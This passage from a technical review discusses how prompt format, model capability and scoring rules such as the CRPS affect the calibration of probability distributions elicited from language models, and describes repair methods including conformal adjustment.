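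Fitting a distribution family to quantiles also requires choices, such as which quantiles to match. The quantile prompt in OpenEstimate includes a worked example for the average home price in a city, with quantiles of 280, 350, 420, 520 and 680 thousand dollars and a lognormal family. A lognormal distribution has only two parameters, so it can't match all five values exactly. Fitting it to the median and p5 gives σ = 0.25, while fitting it to the median and p75 gives σ = 0.32, which is more than a quarter wider on the logarithmic scale.

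Another possible cause is variation between runs. If repeating an identical prompt changes a hit to a miss, or the reverse, on 10% of 178 questions, the coverage of two identical runs will differ by more than 4.6 percentage points about one time in twenty. A researcher who runs each format only once can mistake that difference for an effect of the format. Running each format several times shows how much the answers vary when the question stays the same.

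Prompts for different formats also tend to differ in length and in how much reasoning they request. In the study by Hobor and colleagues, higher reasoning effort by itself made models' intervals wider. All three prompts in OpenEstimate request reasoning, but the one for distribution parameters requests a detailed explanation of the chosen values, while the other two give a longer list of points to consider, including data sources, limitations and differences between subgroups.

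The example numbers differ as well. For a lognormal quantity, the quantile prompt uses home prices that imply a σ of about 0.27, while the prompt for a mean and standard deviation uses small-business revenue with a σ of 0.55. For a proportion, the quantile prompt has the wider example, with an implied standard deviation of about 0.08 compared with 0.05. If models imitate the examples, quantile answers would be narrower for lognormal quantities and wider for proportions, and the two effects could cancel out in the average. The finding of no consequential effect therefore applies to three whole prompts and is weaker evidence about the formats themselves.

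### Stated beliefs and the beliefs behind predictions

Formats can also differ in whether the model describes a quantity or uses it. Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2025) tested this in *AutoElicit* with the weights of linear models, which are continuous. A weight is how much a prediction changes when one input rises by a fixed amount, such as how much more likely a urinary tract infection becomes when a patient with dementia uses the bathroom more often.

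The researchers first asked the language model for a mean and standard deviation for each weight in a linear model, using 100 different wordings, and mixed the 100 bell curves into one distribution. They then inferred a second distribution for the same weights from the language model's predictions. They gave it 25 random sets of inputs, told it to predict the outcomes as a linear model would, and calculated the weights that best fitted its predictions. They did this five times for each wording, and the spread of the fitted weights formed the implied distribution.

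GPT-3.5-turbo's stated and implied distributions differed on all five medical datasets. Capstick and colleagues measured the difference with the energy statistic, which is 0 for identical distributions and can't exceed 1. It ranged from 0.15 for thyroid disease to 0.39 for urinary tract infections. Under the usual definition, two bell curves of equal width have a statistic of 0.15 if their centres are about 0.85 standard deviations apart, and 0.39 if they are about 1.7 apart. This comparison is only a rough guide because each dataset has several weights.

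Capstick and colleagues suggest that either the stated distributions don't reliably represent the model's knowledge, or the model can't apply that knowledge when it makes predictions. They favour the second explanation because the weights implied by its predictions were often centred near zero, as if the predictions used almost no information about which inputs matter. Linear models also usually needed less data to become accurate when they started from the stated distributions rather than from a standard bell curve around zero. This held for all three language models on the infection data, which was private and so could not have been in their training data.

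Part of the difference may still come from the conversion, since only the implied distribution depends on fitting a line. Suppose a model always uses a weight of exactly 1 but adds random errors with a standard deviation of 2 to its predictions. With 25 inputs spread evenly between −5 and 5, the range used in the study, the fitted weights would have a standard deviation of about 0.14, even though the model has no uncertainty about the weight. Such errors would widen the implied distribution but wouldn't move its centre towards zero. The position of the centres is therefore better evidence of a real discrepancy than the energy statistic, which combines differences in centre and width.

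### Role-play and expert protocols

Researchers who collect distributions from human experts often follow a protocol, such as the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), in which a facilitator guides a group through a series of questions. Selby and colleagues tested whether mentioning SHELF or assigning a role changes the distributions that models give. They asked models about typical effect sizes and correlations in psychology, and told them to answer as an expert, a non-expert or a conference of experts, with and without a mention of SHELF in the prompt.

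The prompts had some effect, mainly on the tails. Several models gave Student's *t* distributions, which are bell-shaped curves whose tails get heavier as a parameter called the degrees of freedom gets smaller. Some models gave fewer degrees of freedom when the prompt mentioned an expert, a conference or SHELF. Mistral 7B always gave 30 and a Llama model always gave 5, whatever the prompt. If the centre and scale stay the same, going from 30 to 5 makes a 90% interval 19% wider and a 99% interval 47% wider.

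The centre of the distribution depended more on the model. Most models put typical effect sizes at 0.2 to 0.25, while GPT-4 put them around 0.5. Telling a model to act as an expert in a particular branch of psychology made no noticeable difference.

These results don't show whether the prompts improved the distributions, because a typical effect size has no single true value to score against. Selby and colleagues instead compared the answers by eye with those of six psychologists. The models also didn't go through the SHELF protocol, in which people commit to judgments, hear other views and revise. A model that writes one answer after being given the protocol's name may only be imitating the kind of distribution found in reports on such exercises.

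### One range at a time, or all of them together

A researcher can ask for the probabilities of several ranges in separate requests or in a single one. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) compared these methods on a stock's return on the next trading day. They divided each return by the standard deviation of the previous 60 daily returns and sorted the results into four ranges: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, and 1 or above. Excluding the impossible event and the certain one, these ranges form 14 events, which include thresholds such as "below 0" as well as the individual ranges.

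They tested whether the 14 answers could all come from one distribution. In one case, the model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The last figure should have been 0.7833, the sum of the first two. Someone betting at these odds could buy the two narrow ranges, sell the wide one and profit whatever the stock did, a set of bets known as a Dutch book. The guaranteed profit per unit staked is 0.0334/3, or about 0.011. This is also the smallest correction that would make the answers consistent if applied to all three.

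With separate requests, GPT-OSS-120B had an average guaranteed profit of 0.002, so changing each probability by at most 0.2 percentage points would typically have made its answers consistent. For Mistral Small 3.2, the least consistent of the 15 models, the figure was 0.199, or about 20 percentage points. Its answers were too inconsistent to build a trustworthy CDF from. The models' accuracy differed much less, with average Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216.

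When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions to GPT-OSS-120B in one request, the inconsistency almost disappeared. The change in format altered the reported probabilities, though only slightly in this model. The conversion can't explain the difference, because both methods yield probabilities for the same events. Variation between runs can't explain it either, because 95% of the answers to separate requests were identical in all five runs.

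Seeing all 14 questions may not have made the models' answers more accurate. A model that sees them all can choose any four probabilities for the four ranges and add them up to answer the other questions. Its answers will then be consistent even if the four probabilities are wrong. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by 150%.

Other changes to the prompt had unpredictable effects on consistency. Giving the model the share of past returns in each range made its answers more consistent, but telling it to work out those shares itself made them much less consistent. Adding the company's name or a news headline also reduced consistency, as did the remark "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way". A note saying that the requester's gut feeling was a probability of around 70% had one of the largest effects. A comparison of formats can therefore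 be misleading if one prompt contains even a sentence or a number that the other lacks.

### Several estimates of one probability

*Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) compared asking a model for one probability with asking it for five, each with a weight, and taking their weighted average. The questions concern everyday scenes rather than quantities. The model reads a description of a picture and judges how likely a statement about it is, then judges it again in a separate request that adds a new piece of information.

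The format affected the answers. With a single estimate, 30% of Qwen3-8B's answers were probabilities of at most 5% or at least 95%, but with five estimates only 4% were. The share fell from 42% to 5% for OLMo-2-7B and from 25% to 14% for GPT-6.1 Sol. The models also responded less to the new information. It moved OLMo-2-7B's probability in the right direction by an average of 20.0 points with a single estimate, but only 6.3 points with five. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the average fell only from 25.3 to 22.8 points. Less extreme answers are therefore not necessarily better, because the model may have become less sensitive to evidence.

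The averaging explains some of this. A model that would answer 97% directly might list 90%, 93%, 95%, 97% and 99%, and their plain average is 94.8%, just below the cut-off. Jhang therefore also tried using only the estimate with the highest weight. For gpt-oss-120b, this turned a loss of 2.3 points in sensitivity into a gain of 1.7. For OLMo-2-7B it made no real difference, so asking for five estimates had changed the numbers the model gave.

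The study also varied the wording of the new information. When the prompt attributed the information to "someone" instead of presenting it as something learned, 13 of the 15 model set-ups clearly moved less in the right direction, by 2 to 9 points. This isn't necessarily an error, because giving hearsay less weight is reasonable. However, several models also moved in the wrong direction more often.

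A follow-up study, Jhang's *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026), more cleanly separates the effect of asking for weights from the effect of using them. It asked for five estimates, either with or without weights. Some of the problems have an exact answer. For instance, if 1% of people have a disease and a test detects 90% of cases but also gives a positive result for 10% of healthy people, someone who tests positive has an 8.3% chance of having it. Asking for weights raised three measures of error by 2.1 to 3.9 percentage points. Using the weights to average the same five estimates, instead of ignoring them, changed the errors by less than 0.1 points, so the harm came from asking for them.

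A short instruction to work through the arithmetic brought the errors close to the lowest possible level. So in any comparison of formats, if one prompt leads a model to calculate and the other doesn't, the difference in results may come more from the calculation than from the format.

The follow-up also includes an anchoring experiment on continuous quantities. Models estimated factual quantities after seeing a number that was too high or too low by a factor of 1.5, which the prompt attributed to either a random-number generator or a reliable source. They gave either one estimate or five weighted estimates. The experiment was part of a set of 45 planned tests, most of them about probabilities. Eleven tests showed an effect in the expected direction, but only one, which was about probabilities, showed an effect clearly larger than the minimum Jhang had decided in advance would matter. The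 anchoring experiment also concerns central estimates, so it can't show whether the format changes the width of a range.

### Descriptions and token probabilities

The method makes a much larger difference for survey answers, which are categories. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, asked models to predict how groups such as Democrats or women would answer multiple-choice questions about politics, values and books. They obtained each prediction in three ways: as percentages the model wrote out, as a string of 30 simulated answers in a single reply, and from the token probabilities of the answer letters. The table gives the average share of probability that the model put on the wrong answers, so lower is better. Giving every answer the same probability scores 0.363.

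| Model | Stated percentages | 30 simulated answers | Token probabilities | Token probabilities, temperature adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 | 0.273 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 | 0.296 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 | 0.469 |
| Claude Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | not tested | not tested |

Every model's token probabilities were worse than equal probabilities because they were concentrated on too few answers. Adjusting the temperature fixed most of this for the two GPT models, so their token probabilities contained useful information but were badly scaled. It hardly helped for Llama 3 70B.

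Part of the gap between stated percentages and simulated answers is sampling error, since 30 answers can't reproduce a distribution exactly. Even 30 random draws from the true distribution would score 0.115. If this error and the model's own combine as independent errors do, GPT-4's stated percentages would score about 0.256 when converted to 30 draws. Sampling error would then account for roughly half of GPT-4's gap, but only about a quarter of Claude Opus's.

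Applying this ranking to prices or case counts would be risky because Meister and colleagues measured how well models describe variation between people. For uncertainty about a single number, Epstein and colleagues found better coverage with token probabilities than with stated intervals. Gong and Castro Fernandez did test continuous quantities, and their results agree with those of Meister and colleagues in one respect, in that GPT-4o's token probabilities were far too concentrated until they were widened using known cases.

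Research on models' confidence in single answers gives another reason not to rely on one prompt. In *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs*, Yang, Tsai and Yamada (2024) tested 17 ways of asking 11 models how sure they were of their answers to quiz and reasoning questions. Among other differences, some prompts requested a percentage, some a decimal between 0 and 1, and some one of five grades. The reliability of the scores depended strongly on the prompt. Yang and colleagues suggest that this explains why earlier researchers disagreed about whether models' stated confidence is well calibrated.

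### Comparisons that nobody seems to have made

Several changes that affect people's ranges appear to be untested on models, at least for continuous quantities and with scores against true values.

| Comparison | Closest test on models |
|---|---|
| One range, or two bounds in separate questions | None |
| Bins covering the whole range, or a stated interval | Four ranges of stock returns, with no stated interval for comparison |
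| Thresholds, or quantiles | The same stock returns, with no quantiles |
| Best guess before the bounds, or after them | A version of the five-estimate prompt that begins with a single estimate, for probabilities |
| Different example numbers in the prompt | Irrelevant numbers in questions about stock returns, and anchors for central estimates |

Results from people are a poor guide to what such tests would find in models. Asking for each bound separately may lead people to search their memories again, but a model that receives both questions in one prompt may work out a single range and report its two ends. If the model receives the questions in separate requests, it has to start again each time, but its lower bound may then be higher than its upper bound.

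When asked for probabilities over bins, models may tend to give some probability to every bin, as Hu and Simmons found people do. This could improve coverage without adding any information about the quantity, and the tails would then depend on how the bins are laid out.

The order of the numbers could matter more for a model than for a person, because each number it writes becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next. If it writes a best guess of 100 first, it might therefore choose bounds closer to 100. A model that reasons before answering has probably chosen all three numbers before it writes the final answer, so their order there may make little difference. Existing studies don't establish whether order matters. Hobor and colleagues asked for the estimate first and found very low coverage, while Qin and Andriushchenko put the median between the bounds and found higher coverage,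 but their questions, models and wording also differed.

The effect of example numbers would be the easiest of these to test. A researcher could take the OpenEstimate prompt that requests a mean and a standard deviation and change only the spread in its example for men's height, from 2.5 cm to 1 cm or 5 cm. If the model's standard deviations for unrelated quantities rose and fell with that spread, part of the uncertainty it reports would come from the example the prompt's author chose.

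## Do more capable models give better distributions?

Merrill and colleagues, of the Forecasting Research Institute, found that more capable language models give worse distributions for some quantities, although they are usually better at forecasting whether something will happen. This finding depends heavily on how one scores the forecasts.

### Quantities that grow and then fall

Merrill and colleagues tested 29 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one number. Each model gave five quantiles, from p10 to p90. The researchers calculated the rank correlation between capability and accuracy. A correlation of +1 would mean that a more capable model always had a better average score, and −1 that it always had a worse one.

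The main questions come from *ForecastBench-Sim*, a benchmark built on the strategy game Freeciv, in which several civilisations compete. A model reads a report on a game at turn 60 and forecasts quantities such as a civilisation's treasury or its number of cities at seven points from turn 90 to turn 270. No model can have seen the answers in training. Misreading the report is unlikely to cause errors, since the nine models tested on values stated in it made almost no mistakes.

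The more capable models had clearly better CRPS at turn 90 but worse CRPS by turn 270. To find out why, Merrill and colleagues simulated 50 epidemics in which an intervention cut transmission by 30% to 70%. The models saw 60 days of rising case numbers, without being told what the numbers represented, and forecast up to 210 days ahead. As a control, the researchers used series that rose in a straight line before a sudden fall.

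| Questions | Correlation between capability and CRPS performance |
|---|---|
| Games, turn 90 | +0.67 |
| Games, turn 270 | −0.42 |
| Simulated epidemics | −0.57 |
| Straight-line growth with a fall | +0.59 |
| COVID-19 in 60 countries | −0.49 |
| Measles, 16 weeks ahead | −0.40 |

The control shows that the problem requires accelerating growth before the sudden fall. If there are 1,000 daily cases and the number doubles every five days, continuing the trend gives 64,000 a day after 30 days and 4.1 million a day after 60, though no simulated population was larger than a million. A model that doesn't detect the acceleration can't make the mistake of extrapolating it.

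Merrill and colleagues found the same tendency in house prices in 19 metropolitan areas and in 12 episodes of hyperinflation, though these samples are too small for precise estimates. They chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation series because the growth in each had already ended, so these tests can't show how often the problem arises in practice. The measles data are better evidence of its frequency. They cover 1,339 combinations of an American state and a season between 1928 and 1962, which were chosen regardless of severity as long as they met a low minimum.

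The correlation for the games stays between −0.35 and −0.53 when any one company's models are left out, and it strengthens to −0.68 when each family of closely related models counts only once. These checks change only the models, though, and the 330 questions at each horizon come from only 11 games. Without the treasury questions, the correlation at turn 270 shrinks to −0.26, which could be chance. Leaving out three Mistral models, two of which are the same model under different names, halves the measles correlation to −0.20.

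### Better yes/no scores from the same forecasts

More capable models did better on yes/no questions about the same games, such as whether a treasury will exceed a certain amount (correlation +0.45). Merrill and colleagues also used each model's five quantiles to calculate the probability that the quantity would exceed its median outcome, and scored that probability as a yes/no forecast. For the four game quantities that often fall, more capable models did better on this Brier score (correlation +0.50) but worse on the CRPS (−0.51), so the difference doesn't come from the form of the question.

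They repeated the exercise on measles with nine thresholds, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of outcomes. More capable models had better Brier scores at all nine. The CRPS adds up the Brier scores at every possible threshold, so these models' worse CRPS must come almost entirely from thresholds above the 90th percentile.

A small probability on very high values can greatly increase the CRPS. Suppose a forecast gives a 10% chance to more than a million cases, and the outcome is 1,000. At every threshold between those two numbers, the Brier score is at least 0.1², or 0.01. That would be a good score for a single yes/no question near the top of the range, but added up over 999,000 cases, it contributes almost 10,000 to the CRPS.

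Across the five quantiles, the more capable models' extra pinball loss is concentrated at p90, which they set higher than weaker models do. In the games, the share of outcomes below p10 had almost no relation to capability.

### Were the higher p90s wrong?

The study's appendix complicates the claim that the forecasts got worse. Outcomes should fall below the stated p90 in 90% of cases. Averaged across models, they did so only 61% of the time for the game quantities that often drop, and 21% of the time for measles 16 weeks ahead, so most models' p90s were too low. More capable models came closer to 90% in both tests and gave wider distributions.

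Merrill and colleagues say that a higher p90 helps in the rarer cases where the outcome is large and hurts in the more common cases where it isn't. Their coverage figures for measles contradict this, because on average 79% of outcomes were above the stated p90. Models set p90 too high less often than too low, but the error could be far larger when they did.

A model can be better calibrated and still have a worse average loss, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100 outbreaks each produce 1,000 cases. A weak model always gives a p90 of 500. A stronger model gives 2,000 for 99 of the outbreaks and a million for the other one. The weak model's average pinball loss is 0.9 × 500 = 450. The stronger model does better on 99 outbreaks, with a loss of 100 on each, but its loss of 99,900 on the last raises its average to 1,098.

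Something like this may have happened with measles. The Mistral models had an average CRPS of about 400 cases, while o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and a version of Grok each averaged more than 100,000. A single forecast with a CRPS of 134 million would be enough to produce such an average over 1,339 series. Ranking the models doesn't solve this, because each model's rank still depends on its average.

Forecasts of treasuries in the games were often too high. At the two longest horizons, about half of the outcomes were below the stated p10. The June paper on *ForecastBench-Sim* also divides each CRPS by a fixed range, such as 2,000 for treasuries, and reports an average of 0.639 at turn 270 for nine models. A forecast that spread its probability evenly over the range would score no worse than 0.33 if the outcome fell within it. Unless many outcomes fell outside the range, the models would have done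 better by ignoring the report and making that even forecast.

### Size, post-training and sampled continuations

A separate experiment with Llama 3.1 tests whether the problem comes from a few extreme series or from the way the researchers built a CDF out of quantiles. It compares pretrained and post-trained versions of the 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter models. Merrill and colleagues used Gruver and colleagues' method, in which the model continues a list of numbers. They drew ten continuations for each of 100 simulated epidemics and 100 straight-line series without a fall, and scored them with the fair version of the CRPS. The table gives the median CRPS, which a few extreme series can't dominate.

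| Llama 3.1 version | Epidemics, 16 days ahead | Epidemics, 210 days ahead | Straight lines, 210 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B, pretrained | 1,300 | 190 | 5.3 |
| 70B, post-trained | 1,000 | 230 | 6.4 |
| 405B, pretrained | 1,500 | 680 | 5.4 |
| 405B, post-trained | 1,500 | 23,000 | 5.4 |

Larger size and post-training each made the long-range epidemic forecasts worse, and the larger post-trained model's forecasts were by far the worst. Post-training raised the CRPS at least tenfold on 41% of epidemics for the smaller model and on most (63%) for the larger one. The straight-line forecasts hardly changed.

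These results don't depend on quantiles, so the method of joining quantiles can't be the only cause of the pattern. But the same symptom could have a different cause here, because errors compound when each number in a continuation depends on the ones before it. If a continuation grows by 5% a day when cases are really flat, it will be about 28,000 times too high after 210 days. A model that states a p90 for day 210 doesn't have to predict the days in between. The comparison also can't show which part of post-training is responsible, since Meta's process combines instruction training, human feedback and safety training.

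### What would a logarithmic score show?

Scoring the logarithms of the forecasts and outcomes would reduce the influence of very large overestimates. In the invented example with 100 outbreaks, the average pinball loss would then be 0.62 for the weak model and 0.08 for the stronger one, so the stronger model would rank ahead instead of behind.

Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, explain why this choice matters so much for quantities that grow exponentially. Suppose one forecaster overestimates the average growth rate by ε per day and another underestimates it by the same amount. After *t* days, the first forecaster's error in cases is e^(εt) times as large as the second's. If ε is 0.02, the ratio is 1.8 after 30 days and 67 after 210 days. On a logarithmic scale, the two errors are the same size at every horizon.

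As the horizon lengthens, an ordinary CRPS therefore increasingly favours forecasters who err on the low side. This could cause part of the reversal between short and long horizons even if more capable models were no worse at estimating growth rates.

The CRPS of the logarithms uses the same Brier scores as the ordinary CRPS, but weights them differently:

CRPS(log) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{z ≥ y})² dz/z.

Dividing by *z* gives the range from 100 to 1,000 cases the same weight as the range from 100,000 to a million. The forecast with a 10% chance of more than a million cases would lose at least 0.01 × ln 1,000, or about 0.07, between the outcome and a million, instead of almost 10,000.

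For measles, this would probably weaken the negative correlation and might turn it positive, because more capable models had better Brier scores throughout the range where most outcomes fell. For the simulated epidemics, the larger post-trained Llama model would probably still have the worst score. The simulation settings imply that most of these epidemics would be nearly over after 210 days, so a forecast of many thousands of cases would still be a very large error on a logarithmic scale. If the outcome were 0, and 1 were added to every value to allow for zeros, a single-number forecast of 190 would have an error of 5.3 and a forecast of 23,000 would have an error of 10.0.

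The logarithms of the forecasts and outcomes must be taken before scoring. Taking the logarithm of each finished CRPS gives an improper score, which favoured overconfident models in a simulation by Bosse and colleagues. Merrill and colleagues compared the logarithms of the Llama models' CRPS values and found that the combined effect of size and post-training remained significant. This shows that the result doesn't depend on a few enormous numbers, but it doesn't replace a proper score on a logarithmic scale.

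Bosse and colleagues also found that the choice of scale changed the ranking of real COVID-19 models. The ordinary scale gave more weight to forecasts that missed a peak and kept rising, while the logarithmic scale gave more weight to missed upswings. Before the comparison, they removed clearly erroneous forecasts, less than 0.2% for each model, because these had too much influence on the averages.

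### Does the overshoot cost anything?

Merrill and colleagues reply that the size of an overshoot is the failure itself, not a distortion to correct for. They point to epidemic planning and financial risk, where decisions depend on the tails of a distribution. Whether they are right depends on how the user uses the 90th percentile.

Suppose a hospital prepares beds at a cost of C each and loses L for every patient without one. *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules* (Gerding, Reich and colleagues, 2023) explains that the hospital's best choice is the quantile at level 1 − C/L. If C is 1 and L is 10, the hospital should prepare for p90. Suppose each of the 100 outbreaks in the earlier example requires 1,000 beds. Compared with perfect foresight, following the weak model then costs an average of 4,500 more, and following the stronger one costs an average of 10,980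 more. So if the hospital really prepared a million beds, the CRPS would be correct to rank the weak model higher.

A hospital can prepare only so many beds. If the limit is 5,000, the stronger model's average loss falls to 1,030, while the weak model's stays at 4,500. The ordinary score includes the full overshoot, but a planner with a limited budget can act on only part of it. A hospital that used the forecasts automatically, without a limit, would be in much more danger.

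Gerding and colleagues show that when a fixed supply is divided between regions, doubling every region's forecast may make no difference, because only relative need matters. Overshooting by different amounts can still do great harm. Suppose two states each need 7,500 ventilators and 15,000 are available. If the forecasts are exponential distributions with means of 1,000 for one state and a million for the other, the best division under those forecasts gives the first state only 15 ventilators. Almost half of the total need then goes unmet, but bad forecasts can't cause more unmet need than the supply could have covered.

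Gerding and colleagues found that, in real COVID-19 forecasts, the model with the best average interval score ranked fourth of nine when they used the forecasts to allocate supplies. No general score, logarithmic or otherwise, can replace calculating the user's own losses.

For an investor, the answer depends on the position. Merrill and colleagues mention value-at-risk, a loss that an investment should exceed only with a small, stated probability. Someone who owns an asset loses money when its price falls, so their value-at-risk is calculated from a low quantile of the price. In the games, p10 was no worse in more capable models, although outcomes fell below it far too often. Someone who has bet against the asset needs a high quantile. If p90 is too high, this investor holds too much money in reserve, and if it is too low, they can be ruined.

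An inflated upper tail is more dangerous when an investor uses it to calculate an expected return. If a forecast gives £1 a 90% chance of becoming £0.80 and a 10% chance of becoming £10, the expected value is £1.72 and the investment looks excellent. If the upper value should have been £1.50, the expected value is only £0.87. The reply therefore holds for an investor who borrows to buy because of the £1.72 figure, but not for one who only wants to limit losses.

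### Naming the domain

A column of rising numbers alone gives a model no particular basis for predicting a fall, so Merrill and colleagues also tested prompts that included what the numbers measured. This removed the problem for COVID-19 and reduced it for house prices, measles and the simulated epidemics, but it didn't help with hyperinflation. On eight measles seasons, for instance, the correlation at 16 weeks was −0.25 when the prompt included the disease's name.

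The improvement on COVID-19 may come from recall rather than better reasoning about epidemics, because the models' training data probably includes a great deal about the actual waves. Naming the disease could help the models recall what happened. Weekly measles cases in one state in the 1930s are much harder to recall.

The hyperinflation result is the most surprising, because the models could identify the crises. When Merrill and colleagues asked four models what was happening in each country's economy at the time, 46 of the 48 answers identified the crisis. While forecasting Brazilian prices, Opus 4.6 mentioned that a currency reform might stabilise them, but it then followed the trend and gave a median about seven million times too high. Even if it couldn't predict when the hyperinflation would end, it should at least have given a much lower p10 and a wider range, because hyperinflations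 do end.

More reasoning didn't solve the problem either. Merrill and colleagues ran the tests on real series with reasoning at its lowest setting for most models, then let three of the most capable ones reason more about the named measles series. The correlation at long horizons changed by less than 0.03. In the games, the negative correlation was slightly stronger among the 11 models that reasoned by default.

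### When to expect each pattern

Qin and Andriushchenko found that newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally had better coverage than older ones on ordinary news questions. Yes/no forecasting has also improved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that models have likely matched some of the best human forecasters on the institute's main benchmark.

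These results are compatible with the failures on epidemics and games. Most news questions come with a description of the quantity, and few require continuing exponential growth over many doublings. Coverage also counts a miss by a factor of a million the same as a narrow one. Even on news questions, GPT-5.4 had slightly better coverage than GPT-5.1 but a worse log interval score, which takes the size of misses into account.

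More capable models should therefore do better on quantities that change slowly or can't fall, and on short horizons. In the games, they scored better on the number of technologies, which never decreases, even at turn 270. The risk is greatest when growth is accelerating, could stop abruptly and has many periods left to compound, and when the user bears the full loss from an overshoot.

It isn't clear whether the newest models still have this problem. The November version of *ForecastBench-Sim* gives separate scores for mid-range probabilities and for the tails in Freeciv games. Among nine recent models, capability was almost uncorrelated with either score at turn 210, but the nine are similar enough in capability that a moderate relationship could easily have gone unnoticed. Models that did better on one score tended to do worse on the other, with a correlation of −0.75. Claude Sonnet 5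 was the worst on mid-range probabilities and the best on the tails, while Gemini 3.7 Flash tied for best on mid-range probabilities and was second worst on the tails.

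## Can a poor distribution be repaired?

A badly calibrated distribution may still contain useful information, and several methods can improve it. Some adjust the numbers after the model has answered, some change what the model has to work out, and some retrain the model. Retraining requires access to the model's weights (the internal values that determine its output), which most commercial developers don't release. Other methods require questions whose true answers the user already knows.

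| Method | Needs model weights | Needs solved questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal adjustment | No | Yes, preferably a hundred or more |
| Combining several answers | No | No |
| Judging each piece of evidence separately | No | No, though past values of the quantity help |
| Using the distribution as a prior | No | No, but it needs some real data |
| Fine-tuning on numbers | Yes | Yes, usually thousands |
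| Reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes, usually thousands |

### Conformal adjustment

Conformal adjustment measures how far a model's intervals missed on solved questions and widens its new intervals accordingly. Epstein and colleagues used the additive version, which has four steps:

1. Ask the model for intervals at the nominal level 1 − α on *n* solved questions.
2. Give each interval the error score max(l − y, y − u). The score is positive if the true value *y* is outside the interval and negative if it is inside.
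3. Sort the scores and take the *k*-th smallest, where *k* is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
4. Subtract this score from the lower bound of each new interval and add it to the upper bound.

With 99 solved questions and a 90% target, *k* is 90. If the 90th smallest score is 14, the interval [80, 120] becomes [66, 134]. If that score is negative, the intervals get narrower, so the method also corrects underconfidence.

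The guarantee comes from the same ranking argument as the one about Burma's population. If the new question is of the same kind as the 99 solved ones, its error score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. The adjusted interval contains the true value exactly when the new score is no larger than the 90th smallest of the old ones, which happens with 90% probability. The argument doesn't require a bell curve or a competent model.

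Adding the same amount to every interval makes sense only if the questions share a scale. In FermiEval, all the answers are powers of ten, so adding to the exponent widens every range by the same factor. But if one question is about thousands of lorries and another about dozens, an adjustment of 14 that suits the first would turn an interval of [8, 12] for the second into [−6, 26]. Hobor and colleagues, whose questions ranged from percentages to salaries, therefore scaled each error by the width of the interval:

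s = |y − m| / (u − l),

where *m* is the model's central estimate. If *c* is the *k*-th smallest of these scores, the new interval is m ± c(u − l). With *c* at 0.85, the interval [80, 120] around 100 again becomes [66, 134], but [8, 12] around 10 becomes [6.6, 13.4].

This version makes every interval symmetrical, which distorts the interval when the quantity is skewed. The exponentially distributed case count in the earlier example has a median of 69 and a correct 90% interval of 5 to 300. Even with *c* at 0.5, which leaves symmetrical intervals unchanged, the interval becomes −79 to 217. Scaling each error by the distance from the centre to the bound on that side would preserve the interval's shape.

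Widening both sides equally also makes the interval wider than necessary if the model tends to err in one direction. Suppose it keeps answering [80, 120] but deliveries are centred on 120 thousand, with a standard deviation of 12 thousand. With many solved questions, the additive adjustment gives about [65, 135]. Adjusting each bound separately, so that 5% of outcomes fall below the lower one and 5% above the upper one, gives [100, 140]. This interval has the same coverage but is little more than half as wide. With 99 solved questions, the separate adjustment adds the 5th smallest value of y − l to the lower bound and the 95th smallest value of y − u to the upper one. Separate adjustment would have suited the American health statistics in the study by Hobor and colleagues, where the models' estimates were mostly too low. The same one-sided correction works for a single quantile, such as the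 p90 that the firm needs for its lorries.

The number of solved questions needed depends on the target coverage. With fewer than 19, no finite adjustment can guarantee 95% coverage. With 19 to 38, *k* equals *n* for a 95% target, so the largest error sets the width of every new interval. Hobor and colleagues calibrated each combination of model, reasoning effort and dataset on at most 30 answers, so this applied to most of their adjustments. Coverage still came close to 95% in most cases, but one misread unit could have made every interval for a combination too wide to be useful.

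Correct coverage also doesn't make an interval informative. In FermiEval, the adjustment cut the three commercial models' average interval score at the 99% level by 59%, and GPT-4o-mini's fell from 238 to 109 (lower is better). The true answers all lie between 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and 10¹⁰⁰, so giving that entire range every time would score 200. GPT-4o-mini's original intervals did worse than that, and its adjusted ones were only about twice as good.

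The guarantee holds on average, but coverage can vary widely around that average. It depends partly on which solved questions the user happened to have. With 99 of them, the true coverage of later intervals varies around 90% with a standard deviation of three percentage points.

Coverage can also differ between kinds of question. Suppose a model's 90% interval is always its central estimate plus or minus 20. That width is right for half of the questions, where its errors have a standard deviation of 12, but too narrow for the other half, where the standard deviation is 24. Adjusting all the intervals together widens them to plus or minus 31, which brings overall coverage to 90%, but coverage is 99% on the easier half and 81% on the harder half. OpenEstimate reports a similar mixture, with the best models overconfident on some subjects and underconfident on others. Adjusting each kind of question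 separately solves the problem, but leaves fewer questions with known answers for each adjustment.

The solved questions must also resemble the new ones. An adjustment learned from ordinary quarters will be too small in the first quarter with a strike. A new version of the model or a change to the prompt can make the old scores irrelevant. Also, if the model saw the answers to the solved questions in training, its intervals will look better than they are, and the adjustment for new questions will be too small. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists calibration under changing conditions among the problems for future work.

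### Combining several answers

A user without solved questions can ask several times, or ask several models, and combine the distributions. The user can average either the CDFs (called averaging probabilities) or the quantiles, as with the teams of forecasting bots. Another method multiplies the densities and rescales the result, as if each answer were independent evidence. The table adds this method to the earlier example of two bell curves centred on 90 and 110 thousand, each with a standard deviation of 12 thousand.

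| Method | Centre | Standard deviation | 90% interval |
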